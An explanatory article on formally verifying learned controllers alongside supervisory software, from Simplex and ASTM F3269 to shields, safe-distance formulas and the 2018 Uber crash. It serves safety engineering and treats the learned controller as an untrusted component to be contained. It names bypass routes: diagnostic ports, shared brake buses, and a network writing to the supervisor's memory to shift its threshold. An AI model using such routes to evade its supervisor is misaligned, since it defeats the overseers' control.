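# Formal verification of the interface between learned controllers and supervisory software

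## Learned controllers and the software that supervises them

A learned controller is a program that gets its behaviour from training, on recorded examples or by trial and error, and whose outputs control another system, such as a car, an aircraft, a factory process or other software. It usually acts through conventional code that checks, limits or replaces its commands. Formal verification uses a computer to carry out or check a proof that a system meets a stated requirement in every situation that a mathematical description of the system allows. Engineers have verified conventional code this way for decades, but verifying it together with a learned controller is harder because only the conventional code comes with a description that a proof can start from.

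### One car following another

In a car that is following another along a motorway, a neural network receives camera images and the car's own speed ten times a second and outputs a proposed acceleration, such as +1 or −3 m/s². A neural network is a large mathematical function whose numerical parameters, called weights, are set by training. The network is the learned controller. Control engineers call the system under control the plant, which here consists of the car's engine, brakes and body, the road, and the vehicle ahead. The plant turns commands into motion, which sensors measure.

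The proposed acceleration goes first to the supervisor, which is all the ordinary, deterministic code that checks, limits, delays or replaces the network's commands. In this car, the supervisor takes in the proposal together with radar readings of the gap and the two speeds, and outputs the acceleration that the car will execute. The switching logic is the part of the supervisor that decides which command to use. It computes whether the car could still avoid a collision by braking after a tenth of a second of the proposed acceleration. If so, the supervisor passes the proposal through. If not, it uses the command from the fallback controller, a much simpler program that reads the same radar and commands firm braking. The ride would be uncomfortable, but the program is simple enough for an engineer to read every line. The interface is everything that passes between the network and the supervisor: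 the proposed values, their timing, flags that mark a value as valid, requests to change mode, and anything the supervisor reports back.

The names for these parts vary across the literature. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial by Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), uses the terms primary controller and backup controller, and distinguishes the "desired" input that the primary controller produces from the "actual" input that reaches the plant. Other papers use the terms advanced controller, baseline controller and decision module.

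The switching logic has to look ahead, because checking only the present gap would catch the danger too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but cannot stop in time. They therefore distinguish the states that break no rule now from the smaller set of states in which the system will continue to break none, given its brakes and control program. The difference is harder to see on a motorway. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s, 20 m behind another travelling at 25 m/s. If both start braking at the same instant and slow at 6 m/s², the follower needs 75 m to stop and the leader 52 m. The follower needs 23 m more than the leader, so the 20 m gap is too short to prevent a collision.

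### Models, proofs and simulation runs

A formal model is a description precise enough that its consequences follow by calculation alone. Two equations describe much of this plant's behavior. In each step, the gap changes by (lead speed − own speed) × 0.1, and the car's own speed changes by acceleration × 0.1. The general form is x⁺ = F(x, u), where x is the state (the gap and the two speeds), u is the command and x⁺ is the state one step later. The model can allow the lead car any acceleration between the hardest braking and full throttle, so it does not have to predict the driver ahead, but a proof must then cover all of these accelerations. The supervisor is even closer to a formal model, because every line of its code already has a defined effect.

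In model checking, a program tests the requirement in every state the model can reach. If the requirement fails, the program prints the steps that led to the failure. This suits switching logic, which has only a handful of modes, flags and timers, and it finds sequences that nobody thought to test, such as one in which the fallback controller takes over, a delayed network message arrives, and a flag flips back while the car is still too close. Theorem proving works better for quantities such as speed, which take infinitely many values. A person writes a proof, often that some condition holds at the start and that no step can break it, and a program checks each inference. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, point to two substantial programs with machine-checked proofs of this kind, the CompCert C compiler and the seL4 microkernel (the core of an operating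 system).

The result of a simulation run holds only for the starting state, weather and behaviour of the driver ahead chosen for that run. Ghalan and colleagues, who trained small networks to steer a simulated car, calculate that covering one of their roads fully by driving would mean testing 10¹³³ combinations, because each of the 133 camera positions can have any of ten strengths of fog or darkness.

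Simulation can run the real network without any model of it, which is a large advantage over proof. A proof is about the model, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that real systems generally deviate from their models and that a significant deviation invalidates the guarantee. For example, if the model uses a braking deceleration of 6 m/s² but a wet road allows only 4, the car can crash even though the proof is correct.

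The requirements are statements about traces, where a trace is the time-ordered record of the states, commands and mode changes in one run. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, for instance that the gap to the car ahead never reaches zero. A finite trace that ends in a crash is enough to refute it. A progress property requires that something wanted eventually happens, for instance that the car reaches its exit. No finite trace can refute this, because the car might still reach the exit later. Adding a deadline, such as half an hour, turns the requirement into a safety property. Both kinds of property matter here because a supervisor could avoid hitting the car ahead by parking permanently, and the car would then never reach its exit.

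*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey that sorts verification methods by the class of requirement they can handle, notes that methods for more complex requirements typically scale worse and need stronger assumptions about both the environment and the learned policy.

### Why the learned part has no complete model

The neural network's weights are stored in a file, and anyone with the file can compute the network's output for any image. In this respect, it is the best-described component in the car. It "has no model" only in the sense that it lacks a description of its behaviour that a proof about the whole car could use. There are several separate reasons for this.

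A reviewer can compare the supervisor's code with the requirement its programmer worked from, but the network was trained on examples or a reward signal, with no written specification of what it should do. Ghalan and colleagues note that ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, allocates requirements to components whose failure modes engineers can enumerate, and that the end-to-end networks that drive best (single networks that turn camera pixels into driving commands) are the least suited to this. The requirements that do exist don't refer to the network's inputs. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, observe that engineers state collision avoidance and rule compliance in terms of objects and spatial relations, not pixels. To restate "keep clear of the car ahead" in terms of an array of 640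 by 480 colour values, engineers would have to solve the perception problem that the network was there to solve.

The cost of verification grows with the size of the network, so Ghalan and colleagues deliberately kept their networks small. The four they verified contain between 5,152 and 101,888 rectified linear units, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Each unit has two regimes, so an exact case-by-case analysis of even the smallest network would face up to 2⁵¹⁵² combinations. All four networks only steer, at a constant 20 mph on two simulated roads. Practical methods avoid checking every combination by computing bounds on the output, which loses some precision. Even so, according to *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026), guarantees for controllers trained by trial and error have become harder to provide as those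 controllers grow.

The inputs may be the hardest part to verify. The network's commands move the car, and the car's movement changes what the camera records. A proof about this closed loop needs a function that maps the state of the world, such as a 20 m gap, low sun and some fog, to the pixels of the resulting image. No such function exists. The usual substitute is to take one image and consider all images within some pixel-by-pixel distance of it. But Ghalan and colleagues point out that a set wide enough to include the same road at night also includes images that no camera can form, so a bound over that set gives an engineer little information about driving at night.

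They also tried a physical formula for fog. It matched the simulator's fog fairly well (an R² of 0.848 over the road area, where 1 would be a perfect fit), but it was unusable because the network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's. In the end they blended pairs of simulator images, one clear and one degraded, taken at the same spot. This works but ties the result to that simulator. They think the main limit on formal methods here is describing the disturbances rather than solving the mathematics. That ranking may partly reflect how small their networks are. Both obstacles are larger for a language model that issues commands to other software, because the network is far bigger and its input is whatever people write and web pages contain.

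Little formal verification of such systems exists. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey of learned driving systems, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) write that formal verification of high-dimensional end-to-end policies "remains much less developed than empirical benchmarking", and that most published systems offer measured safety improvements but no guarantees. Ghalan and colleagues call the verification of these policies against real-world disturbances "largely unexplored".

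### The Simplex architecture

Guan and colleagues expect practical driving systems to need a layer of checks around the network. In this design, the network proposes a path, the layer tests whether the path stays inside a verified or rule-based envelope, and a conservative planner can take over. The arrangement predates its use with neural networks, and most current versions descend from the Simplex architecture, which came out of work on upgrading old factory and defence software.

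*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes plants that kept outdated programs because replacing them was too risky. In one anecdote, a research department has a better process ready that needs only a simple software change, but the line manager refuses because the last attempt to modify that code stopped production. The standard protection of the time, which ran copies of a program on several computers and took a majority vote, did not help because of what the paper calls the upgrade paradox. If only a minority of the computers are upgraded, the new version is always outvoted, but if the majority are upgraded, a bug in the new version brings the system down.

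Their solution was to allow the controllers to produce different outputs. Two controllers are "analytically redundant" if both keep the plant within the stated requirements, much as an oxygen mask and a pressurised cabin both keep a passenger alive. The requirements cover what an outside observer can see (inputs, outputs and the state of the plant), but not the controllers' internal state. A safety unit with a trusted controller could then supervise an untrusted one. In their demonstration, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum, a rod that topples without constant correction, while audience members rewrote the control software and introduced any bugs they liked. They report that these changes could improve control but not make it worse. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the same architecture to a semiconductor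 deposition process.

Sha set out the general principle in a 2001 *IEEE Software* article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) summarizes its design as switching between a high-assurance and a high-performance subsystem. Sha's later position paper, *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with sorting. Suppose engineers can verify a slow sorting program but not a fast one. They set a timer and run the fast program under restrictions that let it rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any, then check in a single pass that the result is in order. If the check fails or the time runs out, the slow program sorts the items instead. The output is correct whatever the fast program does, and would still be correct if a person replaced the fast program.

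Control commands are harder to check than sorted lists, because there is often no quick test of whether a command is the right one. Sha's rule for physical systems is therefore weaker. The supervisor accepts a command if the resulting state stays within the margin from which the simple controller can still stabilise the plant, and rejects it otherwise. Many poor commands pass this test. The rule also depends on conditions that someone has to verify: faults in the complex component must not corrupt the simple controller, and the simple controller must run on time and work correctly.

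The arrangement does not depend on how the complex controller works inside, so it carried over easily to controllers that nobody can analyse. Hobbs and colleagues write that the safety argument gets no harder when the primary controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when that controller changes. This is especially useful for a network that is retrained every few weeks. They add that such a supervisor does not replace having some confidence in the controller itself. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) gave machine learning as a reason why techniques like Simplex were becoming more important. In *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), Phan, Grosu and colleagues adapted the design to neural controllers, with a ground rover and an artificial pancreas among their cases. Their version can return control to the neural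 controller after the fallback has taken over, which they note the traditional design does not do. In 2026, Zheng and colleagues proposed a Simplex layer around systems that contain large language and vision models.

Carmakers' suppliers and robotaxi firms describe similar structures, though only in outline. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) mentions a separate onboard validation layer that verifies the trajectories produced by the company's generative model. NVIDIA's driving software pairs an end-to-end network with a safety-certified perception and planning stack.

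For the car on the motorway, engineers can write formal models of the supervisor, the fallback controller and, with some idealisation, the plant. They have no such model of the network that proposes nearly all of the commands, so they need to know which claims about the combined system they can check without one.

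## Describing the interface and stating what must hold

Checking the combined system starts with a list of everything that passes between the network and the supervisor, and a list of requirements in a notation that a program can evaluate. An omission from either list affects every later proof. For example, if a message is missing from the first list, it is also missing from the model, and the proof covers a car that differs from the real one.

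### What crosses the interface

For the car-following example, the list gives the unit (m/s²) and permitted range of the proposed acceleration. It describes the other signals in the same detail, including how often proposals arrive and when the camera took the image behind each one. Timing matters as much as the values. If an image is 0.4 seconds old, a car travelling at 30 m/s has moved 12 m since the camera took it. The list also names any sensors that both sides read, because a fault in a shared sensor can affect both. In this car the network uses the camera and the supervisor uses the radar, so dirt on the camera lens affects only the network.

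In *Sim2Real-AD*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) describe a real interface in enough detail to fill in such a list. They trained a driving network entirely in a simulator, then used it to drive an electric Ford van at low speed on roads in Madison, Wisconsin.

| Item | On the van |
|---|---|
| Command values | Two numbers between −1 and 1, which other code converts into path curvature and a desired speed of 0 to 35 km/h |
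| Update rate | 20 cycles per second, so 50 ms per cycle, of which computation takes 26.8 ms on average |
| Timestamps | Software aligns camera frames, route points and vehicle-state messages in time before the network runs |
| Validity | Checks for outputs that are infinite or not a number, late camera frames and a lost connection to the vehicle's data bus |
| Mode requests | None from the network; people can press an emergency-stop button or turn the steering wheel |
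| Feedback to the network | Speed, steering angle and throttle, but no signal that the safety layer has changed a command |
| Sensors | One forward-facing camera supplies the network's view of the road |

The supervisor, which Huang and colleagues call the safety layer, limits speed to 15 km/h during initial testing, deviation from the detected lane centre to 0.8 m, and the change in steering angle from one cycle to the next. It triggers emergency braking if the network's output is invalid, a camera frame times out, the data bus disconnects, someone presses the stop button, the van leaves a predefined area, or the safety driver turns the wheel with enough force. The network cannot override any of these checks.

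This description is clear by the standards of the field, but it would not yet support a proof. It gives no numbers for the steering-rate limit, the timeouts or the force on the wheel, and no rule for returning control to the network after an emergency stop. A formal model would also have to settle whether the brakes stay on when the driver turns the wheel, because turning it triggers emergency braking, but the system releases control as soon as the driver takes over.

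Ranges need the same attention on both sides of the interface. In the simulator, a steering output of 1 meant a curve with a radius of about 1 m, but the van's wheelbase and steering angle allow no radius below about 4.6 m. The network's speed range is also much wider than the 15 km/h cap. When Huang and colleagues replayed recorded camera frames through the network, it output 32.4 km/h on the clear frames of one scene and 30.0 km/h when a pedestrian was present. If the safety layer simply clips speeds at the cap, both outputs produce the same command, and the network's reaction to the pedestrian is lost. The replay only approximates real driving, and the van travelled at 1 to 3 m/s, so the reaction may not have been lost on the road. Even so, an engineer could find the problem from the list alone, before any driving.

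None of the listed checks concerns obstacles, so the safety layer limited how the van moved but left the network and the safety driver to avoid people and objects. In 20 trials at a stop sign, the driver had to intervene four times. With the same safety layer and a second network, trained on a simpler reward, the driver intervened 16 times.

### The components in ASTM F3269

Aviation has a standard vocabulary for these systems. ASTM International, a standards organisation, first published F3269 in 2017 with uncrewed aircraft in mind. In the second edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), the learned controller is the Complex Function, a term that covers any component that has not gone through accepted aerospace assurance practices. The fallback controller is the Recovery Function. A Safety Monitor decides which of the two should have control,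 and a separate switch carries out the decision.

ASTM calls data or a component "assured" if there is enough evidence to trust it, and trusted components may not use unassured data directly. The remaining component, the Input Manager, first checks that data for validity and for consistency with other measurements. For example, if the radar gap shrinks by 10 m in a tenth of a second while the two cars' speeds differ by 5 m/s, at least one measurement is wrong, because the gap should have shrunk by only half a metre.

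The learned controller's output is also unassured data. *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and other members of the group that revised the standard, shows a draft in which this output went straight to both the monitor and the switch, and reports that the group was still debating the route. In the published edition of the standard, any output that the monitor inspects passes through the Input Manager first.

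ASTM also distinguishes predefined bounds, which the system must never cross, such as a gap of zero, from the trigger threshold. The threshold lies inside those bounds, at the point where the monitor must act for the fallback controller to succeed. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that every operating condition needs both a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a fallback that can keep the system safe. If either is missing, the designer has to add it or prohibit operation in that condition. They also write that the supervisory components need the same assurance as the function they protect, so a safety-critical autopilot needs a supervisor built to safety-critical standards.

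### Five requirements in temporal logic

Hobbs and colleagues confine their tutorial to conditions on the state that must hold at all times, and mention temporal logic as an alternative. Requirements about deadlines and mode changes need that alternative, because they relate one moment in a trace to another. Linear temporal logic adds a few operators to the ordinary "and" (∧), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→):

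- G p means that p holds now and in every later cycle.
- F p means that p holds now or in some later cycle. F≤3 p sets a deadline of three cycles.
- X p means that p holds in the next cycle.

This F is unrelated to the function F(x, u) that describes the plant. In the formulas below, "proposed" is the network's acceleration, "sent" is the supervisor's output, and "received" is what reaches the engine and brakes. Each cycle lasts a tenth of a second.

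Commands must stay within limits:

G (−6 ≤ sent ≤ 2)

The formula constrains the supervisor's output because nobody can guarantee anything about the network's output. Hobbs and colleagues describe the usual way to enforce such a limit, a clamp that replaces an excessive value with the nearest permitted one. The clamp has to handle invalid numbers. In standard floating-point arithmetic, every ordered comparison with "not a number" (NaN) is false, so code that checks for values above 2 or below −6 will let NaN through, while code that accepts only values between −6 and 2 will reject it.

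A fault must lead to fallback within a fixed number of cycles:

G (fault → F≤3 fallback)

This means that if there is a fault in any cycle, the fallback controller has control no more than three cycles later. The engineer still has to define "fault", for instance as a missing proposal, an outdated radar reading or a gap below the trigger threshold.

The deadline has to come from the delays in the real system. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), a marked-up comparison of two editions of F3269, shows that the 2017 wording divides the response time into delays in the inputs, the decision and the fallback controller. The time to recovery also includes the vehicle's motion and any human reaction. These delays increase the gap a vehicle needs. The car in the earlier motorway example needed 23 m with no delay. It needs 32 m if it continues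 at 30 m/s for three cycles before braking, and 35 m if a faulty network accelerates at the permitted 2 m/s² during those cycles.

No command may bypass the supervisor:

G (received = sent)

This is the no-bypass condition, and the safety theorems in later sections depend on it. Evidence that it holds has to come from wiring, access rights and memory protection. A diagnostic port that can operate the brakes would violate the condition, and so would a shared bus on which the network's computer can send its own brake messages. The formula does not rule out write access to the supervisor's memory, with which the network could change the trigger threshold while "received" and "sent" stayed equal.

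Control may return to the learned controller only from a safe state:

G ((fallback ∧ X learned) → recoverable)

Here "recoverable" means that the fallback controller could still prevent a collision if it had to take over again. ASTM's 2021 edition allows the monitor to return control once the Complex Function's behaviour has become acceptable. The two conditions differ because a network can output ordinary accelerations while the car is still too close to the one ahead, so a careful designer would require both.

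The system must not switch back and forth without end:

F G ¬switch

In words, after some cycle no more switches occur. This is the only progress property of the five, so no finite trace can refute it. It is also too strict for a long journey on which the supervisor has good reason to intervene every hour. Nagarajan and colleagues call frequent switching "chattering" and ask designers to prevent it. A limit such as three switches a minute is easier to test than the progress property. Another remedy is a waiting period before control returns to the network. The waiting period must never apply in the other direction, because it would delay the fallback controller in an emergency. The 2017 text adds that repeated use of the fallback controller during one mission may indicate that the learned controller is not working properly.

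A supervisor that never gives the network control would satisfy all five requirements. Transparency rules this out by requiring the supervisor to leave safe commands alone:

G (safe(proposed) → sent = proposed)

Once the requirements are in this form, a program can check them against a model or a recorded trace. Some simulation tools also compute how narrowly a trace passed or failed.

### A contract for the car

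The gap to the car ahead depends on more than the supervisor's code. An assume-guarantee contract records that dependence as a pair of statements. A component meets its contract if the guarantee holds on every trace on which the assumptions hold. For the supervisor and fallback controller together, the assumptions could be:

- The car ahead never brakes harder than 6 m/s².
- The car's own brakes achieve at least 6 m/s² whenever the supervisor commands full braking.
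- Radar readings are at most 0.1 s old, with the gap correct to within 1 m and the speeds to within 0.5 m/s.
- The engine and brakes obey only the supervisor.
- The gap at the start is large enough for the fallback controller to prevent a collision.

The guarantee is G (gap > 0). The contract contains no assumption about the network, so the guarantee must hold for any acceleration the network proposes. A contract guaranteeing that the vehicle reaches the exit would need an assumption about the network, because the vehicle would never get there if the network always proposed braking.

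Contracts let engineers check components separately. The radar supplier's guarantee about accuracy becomes the supervisor's assumption, and a new radar can replace the old one if it needs no extra assumptions and guarantees at least as much. If an assumption fails, as the one about the brakes would on a wet road, the contract guarantees nothing. A runtime monitor, a program that checks conditions while the car drives, could detect weak braking by comparing the commanded deceleration with the measured one, but only after braking had begun.

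### The 2018 Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's automated driving software was controlling the vehicle, a Volvo SUV, with a human operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated, and the timeline in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), comes from the vehicle's own data.

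| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects the pedestrian; the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | New classification: "other", with no predicted movement |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | New classification: vehicle, with no predicted movement |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Classification alternates between vehicle and "other" |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | New classification: bicycle, with no predicted movement |
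| 1.5 | 43.8 | New classification: "other", partly in the SUV's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | New classification: bicycle, directly in the SUV's path; one-second suppression of braking begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Suppression ends; an alert sounds and the software begins a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The software predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. It therefore kept treating a woman walking across the road as a newly detected object. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and the NTSB found that the design did not consider pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

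The fallback deadline would have exposed this problem only if someone had defined the repeated loss of tracking history as a fault. Uber's software had no such definition and reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. An interface list with a validity flag for each object's velocity would have prompted engineers to ask whether a missing velocity was a fault, because the software had no valid velocity after each reclassification. If they had defined a fault as an approaching object having no valid velocity for half a second, the recorded trace would have failed the deadline check well before the emergency.

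The one-second suppression is an easier case. Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. It then withheld braking for a second while it verified the hazard or the operator took over. Uber told investigators it was worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. This waiting period is dangerous because it delays braking in a real emergency. The software would have missed a braking deadline of 0.3 seconds in the first simulated emergency, so engineers could have found the problem without modelling the perception software.

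A shorter suppression would not have been enough. If the software could not avoid the collision within its braking limits, it was designed only to sound an alert and slow down gradually. Under those limits, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and the software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Its commands stayed within limits throughout, so checking that requirement would have found no violation. The software would miss the fallback deadline however long it was, because it never brakes hard in this situation.

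Uber's main fallback in an emergency was the operator, who received no alert when the suppression began. The NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight of operators as contributing factors. She looked down towards the centre console for 34 percent of the time the SUV was moving. In contract terms, the vehicle's safety depended on the assumption that she was watching. Writing that assumption down would have led engineers to ask how the vehicle could check it.

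The factory-installed Volvo system could also brake automatically for pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not prioritise between two sources of commands. Checking the no-bypass condition would have exposed the second problem, since the check requires a list of everything that can command the brakes. Disabling the Volvo system satisfied the condition, but left nothing to meet the fallback deadline if the operator was distracted. F3269 would have called for a replacement or a restriction on where the SUV could drive.

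In Volvo's own simulations of the crash, its system avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, so the real result could have been worse. After the crash, Uber made the Volvo system available during automated driving, kept an object's tracking history when its classification changed, and allowed maximum braking to reduce the severity of an unavoidable collision. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the revised software would have begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact.

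The clearest violation in the crash trace is the delay before braking, which occurred in conventional software with a fixed one-second timer. Engineers could have checked that software without a model of how the vehicle recognised pedestrians. The trace does not violate the rules on returning control or endless switching.

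## Proving safety whatever the learned controller outputs

To prove that the motorway car's contract holds for any acceleration the network might propose, engineers replace the network in the formal model with a component that can output any value the interface permits. The component can do this in every cycle, regardless of its inputs and earlier outputs. This arbitrary-output model takes a line or two to write, whatever the size of the network.

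The result carries over to the real car because every trace of the car is also a trace of the model. Whatever the network outputs in a cycle, the arbitrary component could have output the same value. So if no trace of the model contains a collision, no trace of the car does either. The same proof covers a retrained network, a network with a corrupted weights file, and even a program that an attacker has substituted for the network. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) states as a proposition that all outcomes of "any strategy" are safe under a correct supervisor.

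The proof covers the real car only if the interface list includes every output the network can produce. If the network sometimes outputs NaN, or nothing at all, but the model allows only numbers between −6 and 2, the car has traces that the model lacks, and the proof does not cover them.

### An induction over cycles

An arbitrary component could propose full throttle in every cycle, so the supervisor must always have a safe way out. Let R be the set of recoverable states, from which the fallback controller would prevent a collision whatever the car ahead does within its limits. The proof needs four facts:

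- The car starts in R.
- No state in R is a collision.
- From any state in R, one cycle of the fallback controller leads, without a collision, to another state in R.
- The supervisor sends the network's proposal only if one cycle of it is certain to do the same. Otherwise it sends the fallback controller's command.

Suppose the car is in R at the start of a cycle. If the supervisor accepts the network's proposal, its check has established that the next state is in R. If it rejects the proposal, the fallback controller keeps the car in R. Either way, the car starts the next cycle in R, and the same argument applies to every later cycle. The network's output affects which command the car executes but cannot take the car out of R.

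In the earlier example of a car at 30 m/s behind another at 25 m/s, with both braking at 6 m/s² and no delay, the fallback controller needs a gap of 23 m. Suppose the network proposes accelerating at 2 m/s² for the next 0.1 s cycle. In the worst case, the car ahead starts braking at the beginning of that cycle. By the end, the speeds are 30.2 and 24.4 m/s, the gap has shrunk by about half a metre, and the fallback controller needs 26.4 m. The supervisor must therefore reject the proposal unless the gap is at least 27 m at the start of the cycle. Holding a steady speed requires a starting gap of about 26 m. At 26.5 m, the supervisor would accept 0 m/s² and reject +2 m/s², although neither could cause a collision within that cycle.

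The size of R depends on the fallback controller. If it can only brake, R leaves out states from which steering would have avoided a collision. The largest possible set, which Hobbs and colleagues call the viability kernel, contains all the states from which some permitted choice of commands keeps the system safe forever.

They also distinguish two ways of checking whether a state is in R. An explicit supervisor uses a formula that engineers worked out beforehand, like the braking distances above. An implicit supervisor simulates the fallback controller from that state and checks that the run stays safe and ends somewhere the plant can safely remain indefinitely, such as a standstill for a car or a holding circle for an aircraft. Formulas are hard to find for complicated plants and often exclude safe states. Simulation works better for such plants, but becomes less accurate as the simulated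 manoeuvre gets longer.

### Shields and the safety game

The induction assumes that R is already known. If the plant has finitely many states, a program can compute the largest such set by treating the problem as a two-player game. The supervisor chooses the commands that reach the plant. Its opponent chooses everything else, such as when the car ahead brakes, and wins if the plant ever reaches an unsafe state. The learned controller belongs on the opponent's side because the supervisor must keep the plant safe whatever the controller proposes. The supervisor moves last, so it can take the proposal into account when choosing a command.

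*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) uses such games to generate supervisors, called shields, for hardware designs too complex to verify. Its example is a traffic-light controller where a farm road crosses a highway. The controller may contain elaborate code for traffic flow, but the shield only has to enforce a few properties, such as never showing green to both roads. The shield must work with any controller, so it can be generated without the controller's code.

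In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. In one of their two arrangements, the shield gives the learner a list of safe actions. In the other, the shield comes after the learner, like the supervisor in the car, and takes the learner's action as an input. It passes the action on if the action is certain to lead to a winning state, meaning one from which the shield can always avoid unsafe states. Otherwise it substitutes an action that meets this condition.

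*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) explains how to compute the winning states, using the example of a delivery drone that flies over a grid of square cells. The program starts with a list of the cells that contain buildings. It then adds every cell from which the wind could push the drone into a listed cell, whichever direction the drone takes. From cell 4A, for instance, the drone can go north or east, but in either case the wind could push it northeast into a building. The program repeats this step until it finds no more cells to add, and the cells not on the list are the winning states.

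The remaining cells are the winning states. From each, the drone has a move that leads to another winning state whatever the wind does, as the induction requires. The running time grows in proportion to the size of the game. Könighofer and colleagues write that current methods can handle billions of states, but real applications may need far more.

A water tank example from Alshiekh and colleagues shows why the shield has to plan ahead. The tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, while 0 to 1 litre per second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The game has 602 states, and the shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. With no outflow, three seconds at 2 litres per second would raise the level from 93 to 99 litres. A supervisor that checked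 only the current level could open the valve at 98 litres and then have to break either the wear rule or the overflow rule.

Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that their shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, that action could lead to a violation whatever the learner did afterwards. However, they warn that a learner trained with a corrective shield may still propose unsafe actions at the end of training, so the shield has to stay in place when the system goes into use.

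Guarding against every possible move of the opponent can leave no safe action. For example, a drone may be unable to rule out a collision with an aircraft that flies erratically. Some shields therefore allow any action whose risk of a violation is below a threshold, which gives a weaker guarantee. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that generates shields for small grid worlds. With risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, agents using its shields still committed a few safety violations in a world with slippery ground and lava. The tool can also compute a shield with a threshold of zero against a worst-case opponent, which is the version that matches the induction.

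### The safe distance between two cars

On the motorway, a formula can replace the table of winning states. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed in 2017, pairs a condition on the traffic situation with a "proper response", a manoeuvre that avoids a collision if it starts while the condition holds. For one car behind another, the response is to brake, and the condition is that the gap exceeds

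d = max(0, v_r ρ + ½ a_max ρ² + (v_r + a_max ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max))

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the response time before the rear car starts braking. The rear car can accelerate at up to a_max, and the proof relies on its braking at b_min. The front car may brake as hard as b_max. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues, 2023) defines b_min as the hardest comfortable braking, so the rear car may be able to brake harder than that.

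The table gives each term for speeds of 30 m/s behind and 25 m/s ahead, with a_max = 3, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 m/s². The distances are in metres, rounded to one decimal place.

| Term | Meaning | ρ = 0.5 s | ρ = 1.0 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| v_r ρ | Distance the rear car covers at its present speed before braking | 15.0 | 30.0 |
| ½ a_max ρ² | Extra distance if it accelerates during that time | 0.4 | 1.5 |
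| (v_r + a_max ρ)² / (2 b_min) | Its braking distance from the higher speed | 124.0 | 136.1 |
| − v_f² / (2 b_max) | Braking distance of the front car, which counts in the rear car's favour | −39.1 | −39.1 |
| d | Required gap | 100.3 | 128.6 |

The formula includes acceleration terms because, under the arbitrary-output model, the learned controller could command full throttle until the brakes respond.

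Increasing the response time from 0.5 to 1.0 s adds 28 m to the required gap, although the car covers only 15 m in half a second at 30 m/s. Most of the other 13 m arises because the car could be braking from 33 m/s instead of 31.5 m/s. Each extra tenth of a second adds about 5.6 m, so the proof includes the delays on the interface list as added distance. It counts only delays on the supervisor's side, from the radar reading to the brakes. The network's image-processing time has no effect because the proof does not rely on the network to brake.

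The braking rates matter even more than the delay. If the rear car were also guaranteed to brake at 8 m/s², a gap of 38 m would be enough with a response time of 0.5 s. With the motorway car's figures (6 m/s² braking for both cars, 2 m/s² acceleration and a 0.3 s delay), the formula gives the 35 m calculated earlier.

Shields can also account for delay. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) builds a worst-case delay into the game, so that the shield must choose an action that is safe in every state the plant could have reached since the last reading. The shield was tested in the CARLA driving simulator with a deliberately reckless driving program at an intersection. With longer delays, it made the car brake earlier, and no test ended in a collision. Computing the shield took 13 seconds for a delay of 0.5 seconds, 48 seconds for 1 second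 and 167 seconds for 1.5 seconds.

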